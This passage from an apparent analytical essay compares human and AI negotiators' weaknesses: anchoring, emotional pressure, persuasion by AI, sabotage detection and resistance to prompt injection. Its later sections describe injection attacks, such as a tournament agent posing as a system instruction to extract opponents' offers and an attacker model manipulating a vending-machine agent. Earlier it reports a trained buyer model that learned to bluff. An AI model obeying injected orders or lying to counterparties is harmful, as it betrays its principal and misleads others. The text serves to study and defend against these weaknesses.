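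Some of this suspicion is sensible. Suppose a delegate thinks that half of all such plans contain a hidden disadvantage, and that a rival is twice as likely to propose a plan if it has one. When the rival proposes a plan, the delegate should raise the estimated chance of a hidden disadvantage from 50% to 67%. The delegate is biased only if they distrust the plan more than that, or still distrust it after experts have checked every clause. Street surveys are weak evidence of this bias in delegations, which can check an arms treaty in ways a pedestrian can't.

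Too much suspicion usually makes both sides miss out on a good agreement. But a clever counterparty could also exploit this by objecting loudly to a clause it secretly wants, hoping the delegate will then insist on it. A mediator who presented proposals without saying who made them would weaken both effects.

### Pride, grievance and fatigue

An ambitious first offer can insult as well as persuade. In the two experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, ambitious offers led to more failed talks and less satisfied recipients because they provoked anger. Pride may also explain the self-defeating counteroffers in the Osaka bargaining game.

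Old defeats can have a similar effect. Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues compared pairs in which one person had previously won and the other had lost with pairs whose members had the same history. The mixed pairs were less likely to settle a later negotiation. The researchers had expected losers to feel they were owed something for the past and winners to treat it as irrelevant. A lost war matters far more than a loss in an experiment, so the effect between states could be much larger, though governments also have more to lose by refusing to settle.

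A country may prefer a poorer outcome to a humiliating one, in which case a delegate who walks out in anger is doing the job. Anger is a problem when it comes from the delegate's own pride. A counterparty that gains from delay could insult an ambassador known to be touchy and let the ambassador take the blame when the talks collapse.

It is harder to estimate how much fatigue hurts negotiators. According to one theory of anchoring, people move away from the first number until they reach something plausible and then stop, presumably to save effort. A tired delegate might stop sooner. But in experiments by Petrowsky and colleagues, people's counteroffers were explained by how the first offer directed their attention, not by early stopping.

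There is some evidence that mild strain doesn't make people less persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found no decline in people's effectiveness over many persuasive conversations, often held several in a row. The researchers ran these in four-hour windows, so the result can't show how a minister performs at five in the morning on the last night of a summit. Fatigue is easier to prevent than pride, since a principal can send two teams and let one sleep, or refuse to settle anything important after midnight.

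### Are experts any better?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 comparisons from experiments that researchers had run on both political elites (politicians, civil servants, military officers and the like) and ordinary people. The two groups reacted significantly differently in only 19 of them, or 12%, after a correction for the number of tests. This is some evidence that findings from students and pedestrians may also apply to diplomats.

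Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, checked this result. They removed comparisons that weren't really tests of political behaviour and merged similar ones from the same study, which raised the share to 23%. They also found a more serious problem, which is that only 28 of the treatments had a significant effect on the public and only 30 on the elites. If a treatment affects nobody, the two groups will look alike however much they differ. Among the 30 treatments that affected elites, the groups differed in 63% of cases, but that probably overstates the typical difference, because selecting cases where elites reacted strongly makes a gap more likely.

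Elites look more like everyone else on biases that psychologists had already established. Guntermann and Lenz's counts imply that, before the correction for multiple tests, the groups differed in 5 of 24 comparisons about such biases and in 27 of the other 66. This fits research that Babcock and colleagues cite, in which the wording of a problem swayed professional negotiators, and experienced negotiators of teachers' contracts showed signs of self-serving bias. None of this research tested ambassadors negotiating a treaty, and a difference between the groups doesn't necessarily mean the elites were less biased.

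Experience would help negotiators more if it came with clear feedback. Babcock and colleagues point out that a litigant would have to go to trial repeatedly, and receive much less than expected each time, before doubting their own judgement rather than the judge's. Diplomats get even less feedback, because nobody tells them what the treaty should have contained.

### Catching a liar

Negotiators need to be able to tell when the other side is lying. Autor describes an experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which some people carried out a mock theft of $100, others didn't, and all had to deny it under questioning. Observers who listened to the recordings judged 42% of the guilty suspects and 28% of the innocent ones to be guilty. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right 57% of the time, slightly better than chance.

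A delegate with this ability would get very little protection. Suppose a quarter of the other side's claims are false and the delegate rejects claims at the same rates. Two thirds of the claims it rejects will be true, and it will still accept 58% of the false ones. Suspicion may make things worse, because a delegate who expects lies may make an honest counterparty sound dishonest. When the researchers told some interrogators to expect guilt, observers thought those interrogators' suspects sounded more defensive. The observers also judged more of those suspects guilty, 40% against 30%, though that difference could be chance.

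Diplomats can do better by checking documents than by judging voices. They may also know their opposite numbers well, as these observers did not.

### When the persuader is an AI

All these weaknesses matter more if the other side becomes better at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues, based mainly at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI systems with people in 18,978 text conversations. In their first three experiments, participants recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

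The human persuaders were well placed to succeed. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | Extra points AI moved it |
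|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. In a fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

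The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied.

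These results may not fully apply to negotiation. The persuaders were experts, but the people they persuaded were ordinary survey participants with no instructions to defend and nothing to lose by changing their minds. A diplomat has instructions and something to lose, and usually knows the subject. However, the AI's lead over human persuaders fell only from 7.0 to 5.4 points with better-informed participants. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced negotiators might be more persuasive than the persuaders they tested, and that face-to-face talks might favour humans.

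Still, the historical record of human diplomats comes from talks in which other humans did the persuading. A delegate who has resisted skilled opponents for thirty years may do worse against one who uses an AI to write every message. The AI moved opinions about one and a half times as far as the elite debaters did. If concessions grew in the same proportion, which is a crude assumption, a delegate who would concede 10% of the surplus to an elite debater would concede about 15% to the AI. The historical record would then overstate how well human delegates resist AI persuasion, so a principal comparing human and AI delegates should test both against an AI-assisted opponent.

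Limits on the length and number of written submissions might reduce the AI's advantage and would give the delegate's staff time to check the facts.

Time also helps, because the effect of persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A delegate who can sign on the spot may therefore permanently commit the principal to terms that the delegate would reject a few months later. Waiting several months between agreeing a text and consenting to be bound by it would let much of the effect wear off while the principal can still refuse.

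## Do the same pressures work on AI negotiators?

Language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up some human bargaining weaknesses. Researchers usually test for this by having two models negotiate and telling one to apply a particular pressure, such as an extreme opening price or a sad story.

### Begging and insulting GPT-4

*How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced NegotiationArena, an early set of such tests. In one game, a copy of GPT-4 had $100 and offered a second copy a share. They could haggle for several turns, but both got nothing if they failed to agree. In other games the models swapped resources or sold an object. In some runs the researchers told the second copy to fake desperation and beg, in others they told it to be cunning and insult its opponent, and in the rest they gave it neither instruction.

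Both tactics worked to some extent. Feigned desperation raised the second copy's payoff by about 20%. In the $100 game, a second player that used insults got more than half in 82% of the games that had a winner, while an ordinary one almost never did. But the insulting player's average payoff was about $49, roughly the same as without insults, because the talks collapsed more often.

GPT-4 also gave money away to a confused opponent. It offered GPT-3.5 an equal split, and GPT-3.5 proposed handing over dollars it didn't have. GPT-4 explained the mistake twice, raised its offer each time and ended at $70. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a counterparty could use such errors as an attack.

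GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results say little about today's models. Later studies have tried similar pressures on newer ones.

### Opening prices

When one copy of GPT-4 sold an object to another, the first price correlated strongly with the final price (0.716, where 1 would mean the two always ranked in the same order). This probably overstates the anchoring effect, because the seller's cost varied from game to game, and a seller with a higher cost has good reason both to open higher and to settle higher.

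A cleaner test changes only the opening price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) had sellers open at either $520 or $550 for a camera. With three old models as buyers, the extra $30 raised the average final price by $12.50 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), $14.80 (Gemini 1.0 Pro) and $5.40 (Gemini 1.5 Flash). A buyer that made the same counteroffer to either opening price and then split the difference would have paid $15 more.

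The direction matches the human results, but the sizes can't be compared. Petrowsky and colleagues measured the effect on people in standard deviations, and converting the camera prices to that unit would require knowing how much they varied. Even then, copies of one model probably vary less than a group of people does, which would make the same dollar effect look larger for the models. Shah and colleagues do put people and models on one scale in their house sale, but they measured the opening offers themselves, which doesn't show which group an opponent's first number would influence more. People opened within about $500 of the $230,000 midpoint, while the model buyers opened at $225,000.

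Careful reasoning seems to help AI negotiators resist anchoring. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) compared seller models that were instructed to use an anchor with sellers that weren't. The two reasoning models tested, o1 and QwQ, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, were less susceptible to anchoring.

But reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will use information well. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a Salesforce study, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The two sides had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery, warranty and colour, and each had private priorities. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

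The models understood this information. Halfway through the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with about 70% accuracy. Yet in the 123 sedan sales, the final price depended strongly on the first price proposed and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. The models chose their own opening prices, so this is weaker evidence of anchoring than the camera test.

Sellers did worse when they knew the buyer's priorities. On a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is the ideal deal, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers used the information to please the buyer and asked for little in return. When the two sides wanted different options for the vehicle, interior, warranty or service, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the vehicle or interior got almost the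 same price as those who didn't.

A counterparty might therefore gain by telling such a delegate its own priorities. A person can make the same mistake, but a principal who pays to learn the other side's priorities expects to benefit. Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix this by making both models name a concession and a demand before every offer. Among informed models, this raised the share of failed talks from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient.

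### Pleas, insults and stubborn sellers

The best recent test of emotional pressure comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a separate study from Liu's *Faithful Delegates?*. Models bought household goods from a seller running on Qwen3-30B. For a product on which a deal was possible, a buyer that paid price $P$ scored

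$$\frac{B-P}{B-C},$$

where $B$ is the buyer's budget and $C$ is the seller's cost. In the earlier sale with a floor of 100 and a ceiling of 200, a buyer who pays 130 would score 0.7. Talks that fail score 0, and a buyer that offers more than its budget or breaks the required message format scores −1.

The researchers then changed the seller's instructions. One seller pleaded for a higher price, another used insults and threats, and a third praised its own position and refused nearly every offer.

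| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 0.380 | 0.126 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.354 | 0.345 | 0.089 | −0.019 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning | 0.342 | 0.290 | 0.067 | −0.069 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0.324 | 0.283 | 0.073 | −0.019 |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 0.013 | −0.017 | −0.158 | −0.369 |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 0.766 | 0.695 | 0.499 | 0.117 |

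The general-purpose reasoning models did almost as badly against the neutral seller as against the begging one, although Liu and colleagues say the models showed "artificial empathy" towards the begging seller. Begging lowered the score of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning by only 0.022, and Kimi K2's by 0.052. Pleas may well be much less effective than they were in 2024, although the games are too different to measure the change.

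Insults and threats did far more damage, lowering the score of GPT-5.4 with high reasoning by 0.276, more than a quarter of the surplus. It isn't clear that the words caused the drop, because a seller told to be aggressive may also make smaller concessions, which would leave even a calm buyer with a worse deal. *Faithful Delegates?* avoids this problem in some of its tests by changing the language while keeping the concessions fixed.

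The low scores against the unyielding seller are partly reasonable, because a buyer who walks away from a bad price scores 0. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning scored almost exactly 0, though the trained buyer's 0.117 shows that somewhat better deals were available. Untrained Qwen3-30B did much worse, at −0.369. That score reflects penalties for exceeding its budget or breaking the message format, but doesn't show how much each contributed. A seller who refuses nearly every offer is engaging in ordinary hard bargaining, so the other buyers' low scores aren't evidence of exploitation.

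Models can also negotiate rigidly. Shah and colleagues scored how rigidly each negotiator in the house sale held its position, and people scored between 0.64 and 0.72. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, which means it hardly resisted. The principal therefore has to test the model it plans to use in the role that model will play.

None of these studies of pleas, insults and stubbornness tested the same treatment on people, so there is no human effect size to compare with the figures in the table.

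### Eagerness to close

A delegate can put so much weight on reaching agreement that it accepts a poor deal. In one negotiation before training, Qwen3-30B had a budget of $56 for a beauty product and opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, it immediately offered the full $56. In the main test, it offered more than its budget in 10.35% of negotiations.

When Bianchi and colleagues made an object worth about ten times as much to the buyer as it had cost the seller, the GPT-4 buyer made a counteroffer above the asking price in 41% of games. They suspect GPT-4 had learned to treat meeting in the middle as the whole point of negotiating.

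The models in the supply-contract study by Kirshner and colleagues bargained much as people do. However, according to *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), they were more inclined to agree, which made the deals more efficient but less equal. This inclination suits a firm that needs routine supplies quickly, but would be dangerous in talks about something permanent, where the principal may do better to wait.

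One possible cause is that developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) suggest in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that this training could make a model concede too early, though they didn't test the idea.

AI negotiators are much less likely to agree to unacceptable deals when they reason. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran five-party talks in which each party had a minimum it should accept. Without reasoning, 68% of GPT-5.4 Mini's agreements broke at least one party's minimum, compared with 15% with reasoning. For Grok 4.1 Fast, the figure fell from 46% to zero. Grok reached agreement in fewer games with reasoning (41.5%, against 66.5% without), but every agreement met all the parties' minimums, so the share of games ending in a valid agreement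 rose from about 36% to about 42%.

Staying within a limit doesn't mean an agent negotiates well, though. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning never exceeded its budget in the shopping test and reached a deal in 92% of its negotiations, but it kept only 44% of the surplus in those deals. Whether a person would have kept more is unknown.

### Lies and a hidden saboteur

Oh and colleagues included markets in which either side could misrepresent details such as a product's quality. When only one product was on sale, four of the five buyer models scored slightly higher in these markets than in the plain market. This is weak evidence that the buyers resisted deception, because the score combines the price with how closely the purchased item matches the one the buyer wanted. A buyer that got a good price for a camera with a hidden defect could still score well.

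Sarker and colleagues studied a subtler kind of deception, in which one party secretly wanted no deal and disguised its obstruction as principled bargaining. The same parties negotiated 20 different projects, settling issues such as budget, location and compensation, and each deal needed four votes out of five. After each project, the models in the main experiments gave every other party a trust score, which they could consult the next time.

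The models were good at spotting the saboteur. By the fifth game, honest parties gave it the lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the scoring method. Random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time. The observers of human suspects described earlier were right only 57% of the time, but they judged from a single recorded denial. The models had seen several full games of votes and proposals, so we can't conclude from these figures that models are better at catching liars.

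Spotting the saboteur didn't help the models much. Giving them their own trust scores didn't significantly increase agreement, even though every game contained a deal that all four honest parties could accept and pass without the saboteur's vote. An honest party would hold out for something better and, together with the saboteur, block the deal. Some models also reasoned that a proposal was bound to fail because the saboteur would reject it.

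Explicit advice on how to use trust scores helped Grok 4.1 Fast. In the setting with one tough honest party and three accommodating ones, the agreement rate rose from 45.5% without scores to 58–68.5% with scores and advice. To check whether the advice had simply produced better scores, the researchers gave Grok the scores it had formed without advice. With those same scores, adding the advice still raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. Random scores with the same advice gave no clear improvement over having no scores.

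Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the most accurate scores but gained less from them. In the car sales, too, the models had the information they needed but failed to act on it. A principal can't assume that a delegate will resist a manipulator just because it describes one correctly.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The tests described so far cover pressures that researchers thought to try, but a theoretical benchmark can reveal mistakes without anyone having to guess the right trick. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests models in auctions, markets and games in which players contribute to a shared good. It compares their results with the Nash equilibrium, which can be calculated in each setting, and then pits them against rational and adversarial opponents. The models regularly departed from equilibrium. They conceded too much, gave way to anchors and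 strategic pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

This method depends on adversarial opponents, because an agent that departs from equilibrium may otherwise lose nothing. In a second-price auction, everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever the others do. Albayaydh and Zhao ran such auctions with two small models, 30 times each. Llama 4 Scout, which valued the item at 90, bid 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B bid its exact value only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

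The right bidder still won every auction. Whether the smaller model's sloppy bidding loses money depends on its rivals' bids. If the strongest rival bids 65, any bid from 75 to 100 wins the item for 65, so the sloppiness does no harm. If a rival bids 95, a bid of 100 wins an item worth 90 for 95, a loss of 5.

The same study shows how splitting goods evenly, which looks fair, can waste surplus. Two models divided 100 units each of A and B. One valued A twice as much as B, and the other had the opposite preference. Giving each side all of the good it prefers is worth 400 in total, while splitting both goods evenly is worth 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the two models negotiated freely, their completed deals reached 75.3% and 76.1%, hardly better than an even split. Requiring offers in a fixed format raised Scout's figure to 83.5% but barely changed the smaller model's. The study used weak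 models and few trials, so the results illustrate the method better than they describe current AI.

Liang and Xu's equilibrium benchmark also covers delay, since it predicts that rational negotiators will agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both sides. In their study, more capable models captured more of the available surplus.

An AI model's good play in a well-known game may not carry over to a variant. When GPT-4 had one chance to accept or reject an offer, it accepted almost any positive amount, as theory recommends. When Bianchi and colleagues added one more turn before the same final decision, it started to reject unequal offers. GPT-4 probably did well in the standard version because its training data included descriptions of it.

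### What training changes

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The buyer practised on 802 products against a seller played by a copy of the original model. Software prevented sales below the seller's cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from the seller mistakenly agreeing to a loss.

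The buyer first learned to open very low, but talks began to fail because it had no good arguments for such offers. After about 20 rounds of training it opened more moderately, and from about round 30 it went lower again while still closing roughly 90% of possible deals. With a $56 budget for the beauty product, the trained buyer opened at $10 and settled at $30, bluffing that it could go no higher. The training rewarded a low price and had no penalty for lying, so a principal who wants an honest delegate would have to add one.

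Training cut budget violations from 10.35% to 0.10% and improved the buyer's score against every kind of seller. The trained buyer scored higher when insulted (0.499) than GPT-5.4 did against a neutral seller (0.402).

But the trained buyer isn't clearly less sensitive to pressure. The insulting seller lowered its score by 0.267, almost the same as the 0.276 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Begging lowered it by 0.071, more than for GPT-5.4. Training made the buyer much better at bargaining in general, so it still scored well after these losses. Most principals would happily accept that, even though the weakness remains. A buyer that gets little from a neutral seller also has less to lose, so the untrained models' smaller losses make them look more resistant to pressure than they are.

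In the same study, the neutral Qwen3-30B seller kept about 76% of the surplus in completed deals against the untrained buyer, but only about 16% against a buyer that had practised on that same model. This is similar to the attack on KataGo. The seller may have lost its share more to skilful bargaining than to manipulation, so not all of the difference counts as an exploitation loss. Still, the result shows that a prepared counterparty can take much of the surplus from a fixed model, even one that can't sell below cost.

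A stronger seller resisted the trained buyer better. When GPT-5.4 sold, the trained buyer scored 0.408, compared with 0.182 for GPT-5.4 as a buyer. But the trained buyer closed only 75% of possible deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91%. The trained buyer had never practised against GPT-5.4, so a buyer that had might do better. Fixed begging or insulting personas also don't test how the trained buyer would fare against a seller trained specifically to beat it. The Go experiments suggest that such a seller could find new weaknesses.

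A principal can also prevent the language model from setting the numbers. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* describes a system in which an ordinary program calculates every offer and the language model, if there is one, only writes the messages. A counterparty therefore can't raise the price by insulting the model. The program may still be predictable, and a patient counterparty could work out its rule for making concessions. Such a program would also be harder to build for a treaty, where many concessions are changes of wording.

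### Tiredness, pride and long talks

Some human weaknesses have no clear AI counterpart. A model doesn't need sleep, so dragging the talks out until five in the morning doesn't wear it down as it would a minister. It has no career or reputation to defend, and it normally carries no grudge into the next negotiation unless someone gives it a record of the last one. GPT-5.4's self-defeating counteroffers in Osaka looked like wounded pride. The model may have copied them from human writing, but the principal loses the same amount either way.

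Long talks may affect a model somewhat as tiredness affects a person, because the model has more text to keep track of. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, then went back to $480 and agreed. People rarely reverse their offers like this. In one of the car negotiations, both models proposed packages that made sense individually but were inconsistent from one turn to the next.

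These examples show inconsistency, but they don't establish that accuracy falls as talks get longer. In the nearest recent measurement, from the car sales, the models' accuracy about the other side's priorities rose during the talks. But that measure counts everything a model has mentioned so far, so it could miss a model forgetting something it had noticed earlier. The negotiations were also short compared with diplomatic ones. To find out whether length itself does harm, researchers would have to run the same case and vary only how long the talks last. Until then, it would be sensible to give the model an up-to-date list of offers, limits and agreed terms before every turn.

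## Can the other side give a delegate false orders?

Unlike insults and sad stories, which work by influencing a delegate's judgement, a forged order bypasses it. To give a diplomat a false order, the other side has to impersonate the diplomat's own government, but it may be able to give one to a language model in an ordinary negotiating message.

### Why a model can confuse the two sides

A language model receives the developer's rules, the principal's mandate, any documents, and the counterparty's messages as one long sequence of text. Markers show where each part came from, and developers train their models to obey the principal's part and treat the rest as information. But the markers are also just text, and training makes this behavior very likely but not certain. The model may therefore act on text from the counterparty that looks enough like an instruction from the principal. This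 attack, called prompt injection, is direct when the counterparty puts the instruction in its own message, and indirect when it hides the instruction in something else the model will read, such as a valuation report or a web page.

Most older software keeps commands and information apart. If a customer types "double the amount" into the name field of a bank form, the software treats the words as a name and leaves the amount unchanged. SuperAlign reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that current language models can't reliably make this separation, and that the problem may never be fully solved inside the model. OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

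Negotiation makes the problem harder. A program that summarises web pages can safely ignore every instruction in them, but a negotiating delegate has to respond when the other side asks for photographs, an earlier delivery date or a better offer, or there will be no deal. It must also obey real changes to its mandate during the talks. In Liu's tests, for example, the principal sometimes raised the limit halfway through. The delegate therefore has to know who is making a request, and it can't establish that from the wording.

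### The MIT competition

The best-known case of prompt injection in bargaining comes from a tournament that researchers at MIT ran online in February 2025. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) describes the contest. Each of the 278 entrants wrote a prompt for an AI agent, and the agents then negotiated with each other.

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the differences between agents came from the prompts. The organisers told each agent to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's advice. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each pair of agents negotiated each of these three cases twice, switching roles, which makes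 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per case. The two rounds together had 180,098 negotiations.

The agents competed on four measures: how much value they claimed for themselves, how much the two sides created together, how few messages they needed, and what impression they left on the other side. To measure that impression, AI agents answered a questionnaire designed for people. In a separate check on 228 negotiations, an AI's answers correlated fairly well (0.58) with those of the people who had taken part.

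Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how strongly each prompt emphasised friendliness and empathy. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals, left a better impression and, in the cases with several issues, earned more points. Warmer agents got slightly worse terms than colder ones when they reached a deal, but they came out ahead because fewer of their talks ended without a deal. About a third of all talks in the final ended that way, which left an agent with nothing in the price cases and 500 points out of a possible 3,500 in the others.

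MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics, and other agents walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use everything it learned to get the most out of the deal, and it did well at both. Between the two rounds, however, entrants' prompts as a group became less warm and more dominant. Because entrants chose how warm to make their prompts, the link between warmth and performance is a correlation, and people who write friendly prompts may also write better ones in other ways.

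The overall winner, "NegoMate", made its model reason through its goals, the value of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation.

Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent a message made to look like a system instruction, which got opposing agents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. If an opponent then offered something worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss tried to get it to reconsider by asking a standard question from Chris Voss, a writer on negotiation. The agent was among the best in the competition at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall place.

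In the sale with a floor of 100 and a ceiling of 200, suppose the seller's delegate plans to open at 180, come down to 150, and accept 115 only if the talks are about to fail. A buyer who didn't know this plan would settle at 150. A buyer who has extracted it can refuse everything above 115, so the exploitation loss is 35, even though the delegate never revealed the floor. The bad impression this makes wouldn't matter much to the buyer unless they expected to deal with the seller again.

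### Does the same trick fail on people?

Vaccaro concludes from the contest that different tactics work against an AI than against a person. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, adds that people would probably have recognised the request for private information as inappropriate.

The data support only part of this claim. They show that an injecting agent did very well against copies of one small model that had been told to take all their behaviour from a prompt. That instruction may have made the copies unusually obedient. The injecting agent's ranks also don't show how much it gained from the injection and how much from Voss's question.

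The claim about people is untested, because no person negotiated in any of the 180,098 talks. An early version of the paper mentions a side study in which 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations with the agents. Vaccaro and colleagues used it to compare the impressions agents made on people and on other agents, so it doesn't show whether a person would have fallen for the injection.

Vaccaro is probably right about this particular trick, because a human delegate would see that such a message came from the buyer. But a fairer comparison is an email that seems to come from the seller, and people certainly fall for those. The warmth result also suggests that people and models respond similarly, since friendliness is standard advice for negotiating with people. A better experiment would give human and AI delegates the same false order, sometimes in the counterparty's message and sometimes through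 what looks like the principal's channel. The models might do worse than people only when the order is in the counterparty's message.

### Resistance in 2026

Developers have worked hard on prompt injection since GPT-4o-mini. The figures below show how often attacks hijack an agent. They mostly concern agents that write code, browse the web or use office software, where a successful attack might leak private data or make an unwanted payment. They don't measure how the surplus from a negotiation is divided.

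*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

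The security firm Gray Swan runs contests of this kind with the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan also has a benchmark that measures whether an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes these results from Anthropic's July report on its model Claude Opus 5:

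| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Anthropic published the table and makes the four best-performing models in it, though the benchmark is Gray Swan's. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported.

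OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look far better than the 20% above. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against defending models that learned at the same time, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it sells. GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). If every attempt had that chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would have a 0.7% chance of getting through.

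The two tests use different scenarios, so the gap has more than one possible explanation. A likely one is that GPT-5.6 Sol had trained against GPT-Red but not against Gray Swan's attackers. Similarly, the repaired versions of KataGo held up well against the adversary they had trained on but lost to new ones. A principal should therefore give more weight to tests by attackers the developer didn't train.

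Software around the model can help a lot. According to VentureBeat, 31.5% of attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded without extra safeguards, and 0.5% succeeded with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attack on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones an agent will meet, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. However, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks.

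The closest thing to a bargaining test on a live system involved a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent built by Andon Labs. GPT-Red practised in a simulation and then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of one item to the $0.50 minimum, list an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. The minimum price held, which suggests that a fixed limit can still be useful after an agent has been fooled.

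### When the counterparty can try again

A success rate of 0.2% per attempt sounds safe, and it might be if the counterparty had only one attempt. In a negotiation, every message is a chance to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^k.$$

For $s$ = 0.2%, this is 3% after 15 attempts and 33% after 200. Real attempts aren't independent, though, as results for four Claude models show. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a computer through its screen without safeguards.

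| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row the real figure is lower than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are easy to attack and others are very hard, and repeated attempts help little in the hard ones. The 33% for 200 attempts on Opus 5 is therefore probably too high, but it would still be unwise to rely on the 0.2%.

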